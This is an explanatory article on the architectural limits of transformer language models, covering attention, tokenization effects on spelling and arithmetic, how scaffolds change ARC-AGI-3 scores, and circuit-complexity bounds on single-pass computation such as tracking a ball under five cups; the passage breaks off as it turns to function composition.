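# Built-in Limits of Language Model Architectures and How to Judge When a Model Can Be Relied On

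## How a language model produces an answer, and what counts as a built-in limit

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes a probability for every short piece of text that could come next, based on the text so far. Surrounding software picks one piece, adds it to the end and runs the program again. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all write their answers this way, and all three use the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. The design fixes some things before training begins, such as how many stages of computation go into each piece of text, and these choices limit what the model can do. Many failures that look like built-in limits have other causes, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how the parts work.

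### From a question to the next token

A correct answer to the question "What is the birth date of Chopin's father?" combines the fact that the composer's father was Nicolas Chopin with the fact that Nicolas was born on 15 April 1771.

A small separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the question into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Many tokens are whole words, and many are parts of words. "Chopin" may well be split into two or three tokens, but we can treat it as one here.

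The model then replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in large models. In the textbook form that Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out, this vector is the sum of a word embedding, which depends only on the token, and a positional encoding, which depends only on the token's place in the sequence. (Many current models bring position in slightly later, during attention. The purpose is the same, to preserve word order.)

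From there the vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer begins with attention, the operation by which the model combines information from different positions in its input. For position $i$ it computes

$$\mathbf{y}_i = W^{O}\sum_{j\le i}\alpha_{ij}\,W^{V}\mathbf{x}_j,\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(s_{im})},\qquad s_{ij}=\frac{(W^{Q}\mathbf{x}_i)\cdot(W^{K}\mathbf{x}_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}$$

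The vector $\mathbf{x}_j$ enters the layer at position $j$, and $\mathbf{y}_i$ is the result for position $i$. The four $W$'s are matrices of weights, the numbers learned in training. The vector $W^{Q}\mathbf{x}_i$ is the "query" of position $i$, and $W^{K}\mathbf{x}_j$ is the "key" of position $j$. Their dot product is large when they point the same way. Dividing it by the square root of $d_{\text{key}}$, the number of entries in each of these vectors, keeps the score $s_{ij}$ in a workable range. The middle formula, the softmax, turns the scores into positive shares $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to 1. The vector $W^{V}\mathbf{x}_j$ is the "value" that position $j$ contributes, and $W^{O}$ converts the mixture of values back to the format of the input vectors. Both $j$ and $m$ run only up to $i$, because a text-generating model masks out later positions.

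In a simplified example with only three words, the scores at the position of "father" are 2 for "Chopin" and 0 for each of the other two. The exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, so the shares are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The vector for "father" now carries a lot of information about Chopin. A layer runs several such operations in parallel, each with its own matrices, and adds their results to the incoming vector.

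The other half of the layer is a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix, adds a constant vector, sets negative entries to zero, multiplies by a second matrix and adds a second constant vector. The layer adds the result to the running vector and passes the sum to the next layer.

After the top layer, the model takes the vector at the last position (here, the question mark) and converts it into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The number of layers is normally fixed, so a hard question gets as many as an easy one. To get from "Chopin's father" to Nicolas to 1771 without first writing out the name, the model has to complete both steps, in the right order, within one forward pass.

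Choosing a token is a separate step. The software can always take the most probable token, or it can draw at random from the *k* most probable (top-k sampling) or from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least some number *p* (top-p sampling). Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that the forward computation is deterministic but the output may not be, which is one reason identical questions can get different answers. The software then appends the chosen token, and the next forward pass takes the longer text as input, up to the context window, which is the largest number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

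This feedback matters because once the model has written "Nicolas Chopin", the name is part of the input for every later pass, and finding the date becomes a one-step problem. Intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer is called chain of thought. With or without it, the basic loop does not check the result against an outside source such as a register of births.

### Where the weights come from

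In pretraining, the model predicts the hidden next word in a stretch of text, as Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* described in January 2025. The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this over a large part of the internet. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model produces whole answers, a person or a program scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 model, credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives little detail on any of them.

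A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything it learns during a conversation exists only in its context window or in files that other software keeps for it.

### Four claims that "it can't do that" may stand for

An expressivity limit is a task that no setting of the weights could make a given architecture perform. Theorists have to prove such a limit, usually by comparing transformers with families of circuits. Quanta Magazine reported that Binghui Peng and colleagues proved one for questions of the Chopin type. A single-layer transformer cannot combine the two facts if it has fewer parameters than the size of the domain, meaning the number of bits needed to represent the questions. In December 2024 Peng and others proved that transformers with many layers also fail on certain complicated compositional tasks. Peng said that a larger model can solve much harder problems,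 but that the problems can grow too.

The single-layer result depends on the number of parameters, so it is close to a capacity limit, a bound set by finite size. A counting argument shows that such bounds exist. There are 2^1024 ways to assign yes or no to every ten-bit string, but only 2^1000 descriptions that are 1,000 bits long, enough for about one in 17 million of those assignments. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) applies a general form of this argument to facts. Arbitrary details, such as the birthday of Chopin's father, have no pattern to compress, so a finite model must store them one by one or get some of them wrong.

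Another kind of limit, a learnability limit, arises when some setting of the weights would do the task but training does not reliably find it. Nouha Dziri's team at the Allen Institute for AI fine-tuned GPT-3 on 1.8 million multiplication problems, including three-digit by three-digit and two-digit by four-digit ones. The model then got 2% of four-digit by three-digit problems right. There are only about eight million such problems, and a network of GPT-3's size could store all the answers, so neither expressivity nor capacity explains the result. Tom Goldstein's group at the University of Maryland found something similar with addition. Transformers trained on numbers of up to 20 digits added 100-digit numbers with about 3% accuracy. When the researchers attached extra positional information to each digit, accuracy rose to 98%. Haotian Ye, who worked on proofs of what chain of thought makes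 possible in theory, cautioned that how much of this a real model achieves depends on training.

A model can also have a plain error rate, meaning that it can do a task but gets some share of the attempts wrong. In early 2023, GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. It might have gotten certain pairs of numbers right every time and others never, or it might have had a 59% chance on each pair. An average over many questions can't distinguish these explanations, so testing them would require asking the same question repeatedly.

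Mohsin and colleagues also offer a more general impossibility argument. For any list of models that a computer could write out, they define the true answer to question number *i* as something other than what model number *i* gives, so every model on the list is wrong at least once. They also show that any model that must answer yes or no will err infinitely often on the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Both arguments apply to every computer program, so they are weak grounds for doubting transformers in particular. They also give no error rate for ordinary questions, and the second does not apply to a model that may decline to answer.

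### The model and the system around it

The limits so far apply to a model, meaning the weights and the forward pass. People mostly use a system, which is a model plus a scaffold, the software around it that supplies tools, memory, repeated attempts and checks. A system with a search tool can look up the birthday, so it no longer has to be in the weights. Benchmark designers call the scaffold a harness, and it can change scores by a very large amount.

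The clearest recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026. At each step the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal moves, but is not told the rules or the goal. The score compares the number of moves the player takes on each level with a human baseline. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score of a frontier model at launch was 0.51%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached only 7.8%.

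That was odd, since the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed much of the poor performance to the scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. It also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarizes the model's history when it grows too long. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same weights and a sixth of the output tokens.

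| Date (2026) | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps reasoning between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best frontier model | 0.51% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the November ones from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Scores in the standard column rise as the models improve, and each row shows how the scaffold changes one model's score. ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning GPT-6 Astra did. The model's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard setup and never fell below 96.7% on the adapted one, even with the reasoning setting at "none".

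OpenAI sells the interface it recommends here, and the comparison has critics. ARC Prize replied in July, as The Decoder reported, that a standard setup without provider-specific features keeps comparisons fair. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected to OpenAI's use of the 99.9% figure because the benchmark's own software gives 62.7%. This is a good objection when ranking models. But the higher score is stronger evidence about limits, because the adapted setup let the model keep its own earlier work without supplying any rules or a puzzle solver.

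Other scaffolds add much more. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's mechanism as a program, test it against past moves and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, helped by a rule that reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The agents in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reached 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with a compressed open model on a single graphics card, without training any weights on the test games. They kept files of confirmed rules, discarded guesses and reusable scripts, which persisted across context windows.

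An observed failure therefore shows only that one set of weights failed with one scaffold, one prompt and one way of sampling. Calling the failure built in is a claim about all the settings nobody tried. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% and Inkling 2 Small, a model from the same month, at 2.55%. Anyone who had tested only the smaller model could easily have mistaken its score for a property of the technology. A success refutes a supposed limit only for problems of the size tested, so it does not refute a theorem about ever larger problems.

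### Whether the transformer is near its ceiling

Some researchers think the theorems and the failures are evidence of the same limits. Dziri's team gave GPT-4 logic puzzles about who lives in which house. It solved all of those with two houses and two attributes per house, 10% of those with four of each, and none with five of each. This drop in accuracy as the number of facts to combine grew is roughly what Peng's results suggest would happen. Quanta Magazine concluded that chain of thought merely extends a model's pattern matching, and that for any given system there will always be some compositional task it can't do. In Live Science's 2026 article *'Not how you build a digital mind'*, Federico Nanni of the Alan Turing Institute said that "we've basically found the limits of transformers". Peiyang Song of Caltech, co-author of a survey of reasoning failures, was more cautious in the same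 article, saying that scaling alone is unlikely to fix all of these failures and that human-level reasoning may require changes to the architecture.

However, such ceilings often move. OpenAI concluded that evaluations rarely measure a model in isolation. ARC Prize had expected models to keep needing more moves than people even in games they solved, but GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, used fewer moves than the median human on 96% of levels. Outside games, Faisal cites the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced working with Claude.

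Results this year have counted against the strong version of the ceiling claim. Peng's theorems still hold, but they do not establish the problem size at which a current system fails, and people who inferred that size from test scores have tended to put it too low. Song's version is harder to judge because the architecture it concerns may be changing. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that part of Astra's design runs data through the same layers repeatedly, an arrangement known as a looped transformer. Raschka, who writes on machine learning, suspected that the original press account described the method incorrectly, and observed that reused layers add hidden computation before each token just as ordinary layers do. If the report is right, some of Astra's gain might support Song's view.

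Sceptics have also moved from questioning whether models can do such tasks to questioning how dependably they do them. ARC Prize found that Astra kept notes on each game in a compact algebraic shorthand. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, saw this as vindicating a long campaign for symbolic world models. He called the system impressive but said the key unknown was how robust the ability is. He expected the best results where answers can be verified and trouble in open-ended work. ARC-AGI-3 cannot settle whether he is right, because its games are deterministic and closed. One early report on the successor model fits his expectation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, found that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted.

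## What tokens hide from the model

A tokenizer uses a fixed list of tokens, which its designers compile before training begins. Most designers build the list with byte-pair encoding, an old data-compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch adapted to language in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015). Translation systems of the time typically had a vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and no good way to handle others. Single-letter tokens would have covered every word, but they make a text much longer and so require more computation. Byte-pair encoding gives common words a token of their own and breaks rare words into pieces.

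### Merging the commonest pair

The example in Sennrich and colleagues' code is a corpus of four words: "low" (five times), "lower" (twice), "newest" (six times) and "widest" (three times). The program splits each word into letters, adds an end mark, and counts how often each pair of neighbouring symbols occurs. "L" and "o" occur together seven times, "w" and "e" eight times, and "e" and "s" nine times, six of them in "newest" and three in "widest". The program joins "e" and "s" into a new token and counts again.

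| Round | Commonest pair | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + end mark | 9 | est, at the end of a word |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

When several pairs tie, the program takes the one it found first. After five rounds, it can split "lowest", a word absent from its training text, into "low" and "est". The designers choose the number of rounds, which sets the size of the vocabulary. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 tokens.

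GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", but when a space comes before the word, as in the middle of a sentence, the whole word is one token. It splits 987654321 into "987", "654" and "321", because OpenAI added a rule that splits numbers into groups of three digits from the left. Without such a rule, numbers are split inconsistently. *Tokenization counts* (Singh and Strouse, 2024) showed that GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for some three-digit numbers but not others, so it split numbers of the same length in different ways.

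### Spelling as a fact about each token

The model receives text as numerical identifiers, not letters. For the three pieces of "strawberry" it receives 496, 675 and 15717, and it looks up a vector for each. The identifiers are arbitrary, so nothing about 15717, the one for "berry", indicates two r's. The model has to learn that spelling from its training text, as it learns other facts. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) describes this as inferring spelling from statistical patterns. Useful clues include typing errors, acronyms, alphabetical lists and passages where somebody spells a word aloud. "Strawberry" with a capital letter has different identifiers, and the model has to learn their spelling too.

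Models' difficulty with spelling is a learnability problem. Predicting the next word seldom depends on knowing how the last one is spelled, so training does little to teach spelling. Tokenization loses no information, since software can turn the identifiers back into exactly the same text. A model also has room to store the spellings. A table for 100,000 tokens, at six letters each and five bits per letter, would take less than 400 kilobytes, tiny beside its billions of weights. The model may also fail to use what it has learned. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examined models' internal workings on questions such as how many i's there are in "distribution", and reported that later layers suppress information that earlier layers encode.

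### Counting, reversing and rhyming

To count the r's in "strawberry" in one forward pass, the model needs the number in each piece (one in "str", none in "aw", two in "berry") and then has to add them. Reversing the word also requires the order of the letters, since swapping the three pieces only gives "berryawstr". The model then has to build "yrrebwarts" from fragments that rarely occur together. Rhyme depends on sound, which even the letters don't reliably show. "Tough" and "though" differ by one letter and don't rhyme, while "two" and "blue" rhyme but have no letters in common. The model has to learn pronunciation separately, from sources such as verse and rhyming dictionaries.

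*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) measured how this splitting affects character tasks, including counting the letters in a string, in eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Without written reasoning, letter-counting accuracy on English words fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, counted 11 letters in "undeclared", which has ten and which its tokenizer splits into "unde", "cl" and "ared".

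Words with more tokens also tend to be longer, which probably explains part of the drop. The researchers also tried random strings of the same lengths as the English words. Across all the tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a significant difference. Random strings contain few common sequences, so the tokenizer cuts them into tokens of about 1.9 characters, against 3.2 for English, and each token hides fewer letters. If unfamiliar words were the main problem, the random strings should have been harder.

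### "Strawberry" then and now

In 2024, "How many r's are there in 'strawberry'?" became the internet's standard example of a silly AI failure. *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that most models of that generation miscounted letters about half the time.

The main remedy since then has been to have the model spell the word out first. Once it has written "s, t, r, a, w" and so on, each letter is its own token. Reasoning models often do this without being asked. Hou and colleagues tested the effect by giving models a record of keystrokes and asking for the final text. GPT-4 got 0% right, and GPT-5, a reasoning model from 2025, got 100%. But spelling out takes many more tokens. GPT-5 used about 1,000 per answer on the keystroke tasks, while GPT-4 used about 22. On ciphers, GPT-5 used about 10,000 tokens and still got only 40% exactly right. A model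 with a code tool can avoid most of this by running a one-line program that counts or reverses the letters.

The best current models are much stronger, even without tools. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models in November on tasks that most people find easy. It gives no separate score for counting letters, but its maths and symbols category includes reversing and editing strings, sorting, and following rules about symbols. A model gets credit for a set of four similar questions only if it answers all four correctly on each of four attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3% in this category at its highest reasoning setting and 57.2% at its lowest, where it averaged 14 tokens of reasoning per question across the whole test.

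The lower figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that got 96.5% of single attempts right, with its errors scattered evenly, would also score about 57% under this rule. Still, the gap suggests that Astra relies on writing out its steps for these tasks. Across the 18 models, more reasoning raised the score for reordering and reversing strings by 26 points on average. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was an exception, scoring 95.8% on maths and symbols at its low setting and 97.5% at its highest, although its low setting already used nearly 800 tokens of reasoning per question. People also make mistakes with letters. When Kelly and colleagues asked four human testers to list the capital letters in a sentence, three left one out or added one.

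Consumer products still sometimes make the old errors. In April 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could now count the r's in "strawberry", but users promptly got it to fail on "cranberry" (TechRadar, 2026). This is expected if a model learns spelling token by token, because a correction for one word may not carry over to similar words. In September a viral video showed ChatGPT's voice mode miscounting the e's in "seventeen". An OpenAI employee explained that the feature ran on an older voice model, not GPT-6 (Landymore, 2026, *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*).

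Some character tasks would probably be hard for a model even if it knew the spelling of every token. Larni and colleagues also asked their models for the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words, which requires keeping a running count over thousands of characters. The best model got 6.75% right. The researchers recommend using ordinary code for such jobs.

### Digits grouped from the wrong end

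People group digits from the right, as in 8,302,080, so that the groups line up with thousands and millions. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 group them from the left, so 8302080 becomes "830", "208" and "0". The two groupings match for a nine-digit number but differ for numbers of most other lengths.

Singh and Strouse tested whether the direction in which a tokenizer groups digits affects addition. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 90 problems with numbers of seven to nine digits, after eight worked examples. They compared plain numbers with numbers containing commas, which forced the tokenizer to group digits from the right. The commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, so the gain didn't come simply from a familiar format. Padding the problems with extra tokens didn't help, so extra computation doesn't explain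 the gain either.

GPT-3.5's errors were strangely regular. When the answer had as many digits as one of the numbers being added, the grouping made little difference. When a final carry made the answer longer, accuracy with left grouping fell to 8.25%, and in almost every wrong answer the first three digits were right and the fourth was wrong. Working through an example shows why the fourth digit is the awkward one:

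$$8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536$$

The leading groups, 830 and 352, add up to 1183 with the carry from the next group. But the tokenizer splits the answer into "118", "315" and "36", so the fourth digit, the 3 in 1183, has to go at the start of the second token. Singh and Strouse suspected this kind of misalignment, though they did not trace the calculation inside the model.

GPT-3.5 recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy when it first rewrote the problem with commas and then solved it, which is the numerical version of spelling a word out. The gap was smaller in a later version of GPT-4 and grew again in GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers presumed to be a smaller model. These are all models from 2023, so the percentages are history, but the mechanism applies to any tokenizer that groups digits from the left. (Long additions also need carries worked out in sequence, a separate difficulty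 that no tokenizer removes.)

A more direct remedy is to give every digit its own token, as PaLM, Mistral and the first two generations of Llama did. This keeps place value exact but makes numbers take up more tokens, as the survey *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Developers have not settled on this method, and Meta's Llama 3.1 went back to grouping digits in threes from the left. *IGC* (2025), which proposed building a calculator into that model, notes that which token holds a given digit, counting from the right, depends on the length of the whole number. Singh and Strouse said the decisive experiment would be to train the same model on the same data with different number tokens, but it was too expensive for academics.

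### What other languages pay

Byte-pair encoding merges sequences that are common in its training text, which usually contains far more English than any other language. Other languages get fewer merges, so the same content takes more tokens. Researchers measure this with the token premium, the number of tokens in a text divided by the number in its English version. *Inherited Weights* (2026) explains that a text with a premium of 2 uses twice as much of the context window as its English version, and costs twice as much where providers charge by the token. The paper found premiums of 1.15 and 1.22 for two Brazilian Portuguese translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights under the same tokenizer.

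The differences can be much larger. In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (2026), Bengali had a premium of 1.56 under GPT-4o's tokenizer and about 4.5 under the tokenizers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. At a premium of 4.5, a context window that holds 450 pages of an English book holds 100 pages of the same book in Bengali. Yoruba had the highest premium of all under GPT-4o's tokenizer even though it uses the Latin alphabet, so script isn't the only cause.

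*Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found the most extreme premium, 19 for Shan, a language of Myanmar, with the tokenizer used by GPT-2 and GPT-3. With the tokenizer for the multilingual version of BERT, an older Google model, Shan seemed to need less than half as many tokens as English. That low count may be misleading. *Inherited Weights* warns that a tokenizer that doesn't cover a script may replace long stretches of text with a single "unknown" token, which lowers the count by discarding the text.

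A high premium probably makes answers worse as well as more expensive, because the model has to assemble each word from more fragments and can fit less text in its context window. It is hard to say how much worse, because languages with high premiums often also have little training text, which would lower quality under any tokenizer.

### Models that read bytes

Byte-level models process text as bytes instead of tokens. A byte is the unit in which computers store text, and it has only 256 possible values. Each English letter takes one byte, so the model receives the full spelling of each word. The drawback is that English text has roughly four times as many bytes as tokens. Attention compares every position with all the earlier ones, so it would have to make about 16 times as many comparisons.

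Newer designs therefore group the bytes inside the model. *Byte Latent Transformer* (Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that gathers bytes into patches of varying length. A patch ends where the next byte is hard to predict, so predictable stretches form longer patches and the large central network uses more of its computation on the difficult parts. The design matched the performance of models with ordinary tokens at sizes up to 8 billion parameters.

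H-Net, from *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (2025), learns during training where to split its input into chunks. An encoder reads the bytes, a routing module predicts the boundaries, the main network processes the chunks, and a decoder turns its output back into bytes. Designers can nest these stages. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (2026) gives the example of two stages that each shorten the sequence threefold, for a total reduction of ninefold. H-Net's gains were larger on Chinese, code and DNA than on English.

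Neither design makes character tasks easy. Hou and colleagues note that models without tokens still struggle with them, plausibly because the main network still works on chunks, and information about single letters can be lost when a chunk is packed into a vector and unpacked again. Byte-level input also doesn't treat languages equally. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) lists it among the proposed remedies for token premiums, but a Bengali letter takes three bytes and an English letter takes one, so Bengali sequences are longer until the model learns to group the bytes well.

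## How much can be computed in a single pass

A model has a fixed number of layers to predict what comes next, whether it reads tokens or bytes. Each layer processes all positions at the same time, using only the output of the layer below. A layer can perform only a short chain of dependent steps, so a long chain has to spread over many layers. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls this limit a fixed sequential depth.

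### Following a ball under five cups

Five cups stand in a row with a ball under one of them. A text lists *n* swaps, such as "swap the cups in positions 2 and 5", and then asks where the ball is. A person follows the ball one swap at a time. A model that has to answer without writing anything down must do all the tracking in its layers. If it used one layer per swap, a model with 100 layers could track the ball through at most 100 swaps.

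A model can do much better by combining swaps before locating the ball. Swaps 1 and 2 together amount to one rearrangement of the five cups, and so do swaps 3 and 4. The model can work out all these pairs at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, the fours into eights, and so on. Five cups have only 120 possible rearrangements, so combining two of them means looking up one entry in a table of 14,400. A thousand swaps take 10 rounds and a million take 20. The number of rounds grows very slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

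With three cups there is a method that needs no such rounds. Number the positions 0, 1 and 2, and let $s$ be the sum of the two positions in a swap. The swap then moves the ball from position $x$ to position $s-x$, if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 3. (This also works when the ball is under the cup that stays put.) After *n* swaps the ball is at

$$x_n \equiv s_n - s_{n-1} + s_{n-2} - \dots + (-1)^{n-1}s_1 + (-1)^n x_0 \pmod 3$$

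Suppose the ball starts at 0 and the swaps are 0 with 1, 1 with 2, and 0 with 2. The sums are 1, 3 and 2, and the formula gives 2 − 3 + 1 − 0 = 0. Tracking the ball through each swap gives the same result, since it moves from 0 to 1 to 2 and back to 0. The formula doesn't use the ball's intermediate positions, so a machine can add all the terms at once.

The rearrangements of three cups form what mathematicians call a solvable group, which roughly means that a few stages of counting can replace the step-by-step work. The rearrangements of four cups also form a solvable group, but those of five cups don't. Constant-depth shortcuts exist for solvable groups, according to *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026), but nobody knows one for five cups, and most theorists believe there is none.

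### AC0, TC0 and the fixed-depth theorem

Theorists make this precise with circuits. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes a yes or no from its inputs. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length *n*. In the three classes below, the size can grow no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

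| Class | Depth as *n* grows | Gates | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | Constant | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | Adding two numbers |
| TC0 | Constant | The same, plus majority gates | Telling whether a count is odd; three cups |
| NC1 | Proportional to log *n* | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | Five cups |

A majority gate outputs yes if more than half of its inputs are yes, and AC0 circuits provably cannot compute this. TC0 is therefore strictly larger than AC0, and NC1 contains both.

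To compare a transformer with these classes, theorists build a circuit that imitates it. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe the basic argument, in which small circuits carry out each part of a layer and are then joined. If every number in the model has at most a fixed multiple of log *n* bits, it has only polynomially many possible values, so a polynomial-size table can hold the results of an operation like the exponential in the softmax. Attention is the hard part because it must add up contributions from up to *n* positions. Majority gates can do this in constant depth, but AND, OR and NOT gates alone cannot. Each position has its own copy of these circuits, and the copies run in parallel, so they add to the size but not the depth.

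If the circuit for one layer has depth 10, then 100 layers have depth 1,000, whether the input is ten tokens long or a million. This fixed depth leads to the theorem that a transformer with a constant number of layers, softmax attention and $O(\log n)$ bits of precision can solve a yes-or-no problem only if it is in TC0.

The limit depends on how much precision the model is assumed to have. With unlimited precision, a single number could hold an entire document, which no real model can do. With a constant number of bits, the limit drops to AC0. For example, if numbers have eight bits after the point, the smallest positive value is 1/256, so a model that spreads its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens gives each token a weight that rounds to zero. Logarithmic precision falls between these extremes. For a million tokens, log *n* is about 20, not far from the 16 or 32 bits that real systems usually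 use.

Results in this field depend heavily on choices such as positional encoding and layer normalization, and *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) lists eight of them. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that most stop mattering once the model can add filler symbols to its input, which give it more positions to work in. Only precision and depth still matter. Transformers with this padding and logarithmic precision can solve exactly the problems in TC0, and wider vectors or still more precise numbers don't let them solve any others.

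One remedy is therefore to run the same layers repeatedly. Svete and colleagues proved that if the number of repeats grows with log *n*, padded transformers can solve a class of problems that contains NC1, so they can follow the ball under five cups. The theorem would still apply to the looped design that *Fortune* reported for GPT-6 Astra unless its repeats increased with the length of the input, because a fixed number of repeats is equivalent to a larger fixed depth. Another remedy is a different architecture. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) reports that one version of Gated DeltaNet, a design that updates a fixed-size memory at each token, can track any system with finitely many states. Mamba, an earlier design with a fixed-size memory, is within TC0, as transformers are.

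The theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit, but a context window is finite. The pairing method needs about 20 rounds for a million swaps, so a model with 100 layers would have five layers for each round. That is probably enough to follow five cups across any list that fits in a present-day window, if the weights were set for it. It is hard to be more exact about current models. Commenters on a post at the blog Computational Complexity (2025) noted that the big laboratories no longer publish their layer counts, and that results about growing inputs are difficult to match to real systems.

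Training does not reliably find such weights. *Learning to Read Events* notes that trained models learn shortcuts that work at the lengths they trained on but fail on longer inputs. It also observes that a model usually reads each event correctly but makes mistakes when combining them. A current model that loses track of the ball after 50 swaps has most likely reached a learnability limit. The expressivity limit, if there is one, would appear only with many more swaps.

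### The unproved step

The fixed-depth theorem is proved, but the argument about cups also requires that the five-cup problem lie outside TC0. In 1989 David Barrington proved that the problem is complete for NC1, which means that constant-depth circuits for it would yield constant-depth circuits for everything in NC1. Following one ball is no easier in this sense, because five copies of a circuit that follows one ball, one for each starting position, would track all five cups. So the five-cup problem lies outside TC0 if and only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes.

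In early December 2026 this was still a conjecture, and both of the November papers on state tracking cited above assume it. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) reports that researchers lack strong lower bounds for threshold circuits, the kind TC0 allows, even at depth three. Kolaitis and Sengupta noted in August that it is unknown whether TC0 contains every problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, a far larger class than NC1.

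This assumption may be less safe than it seems, because several like it failed in 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) recounts that several leading conjectures about how much time problems require were disproved within a few weeks in October. One was that 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, takes essentially $n^2$ steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams solved it in $O(n^{1.9992})$. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, a much more widely used assumption, was also disproved. In each case, a better method existed but had not been found. A constant-depth method for five cups would be a similar surprise.

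A proof in the other direction may also be closer than it was. In November Anthropic published a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P versus NP question. Lance Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), called it the most important complexity result of the year so far, but said it gives no technique for separating the traditional classes, because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones. He still held that view on 3 December, when he wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) that he did not expect to see P ≠ NP proved in his lifetime. Scott Aaronson, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), had come to feel the opposite after OpenAI proved lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, which he had never expected to be much easier to prove than P ≠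 NP. Neither was writing about TC0 and NC1, but if Aaronson is right about the pace of progress, the question of whether those classes are equal might well be settled soon too.

### A bound that needs no conjecture

If the cup game has a million cups instead of five, a single shuffle becomes a table that fills much of the input. To track the ball, the model has to look up where the first table sends it, look up the result in the second table, and so on. This is called function composition, and the question about the birth date of Chopin's father is an example of it.

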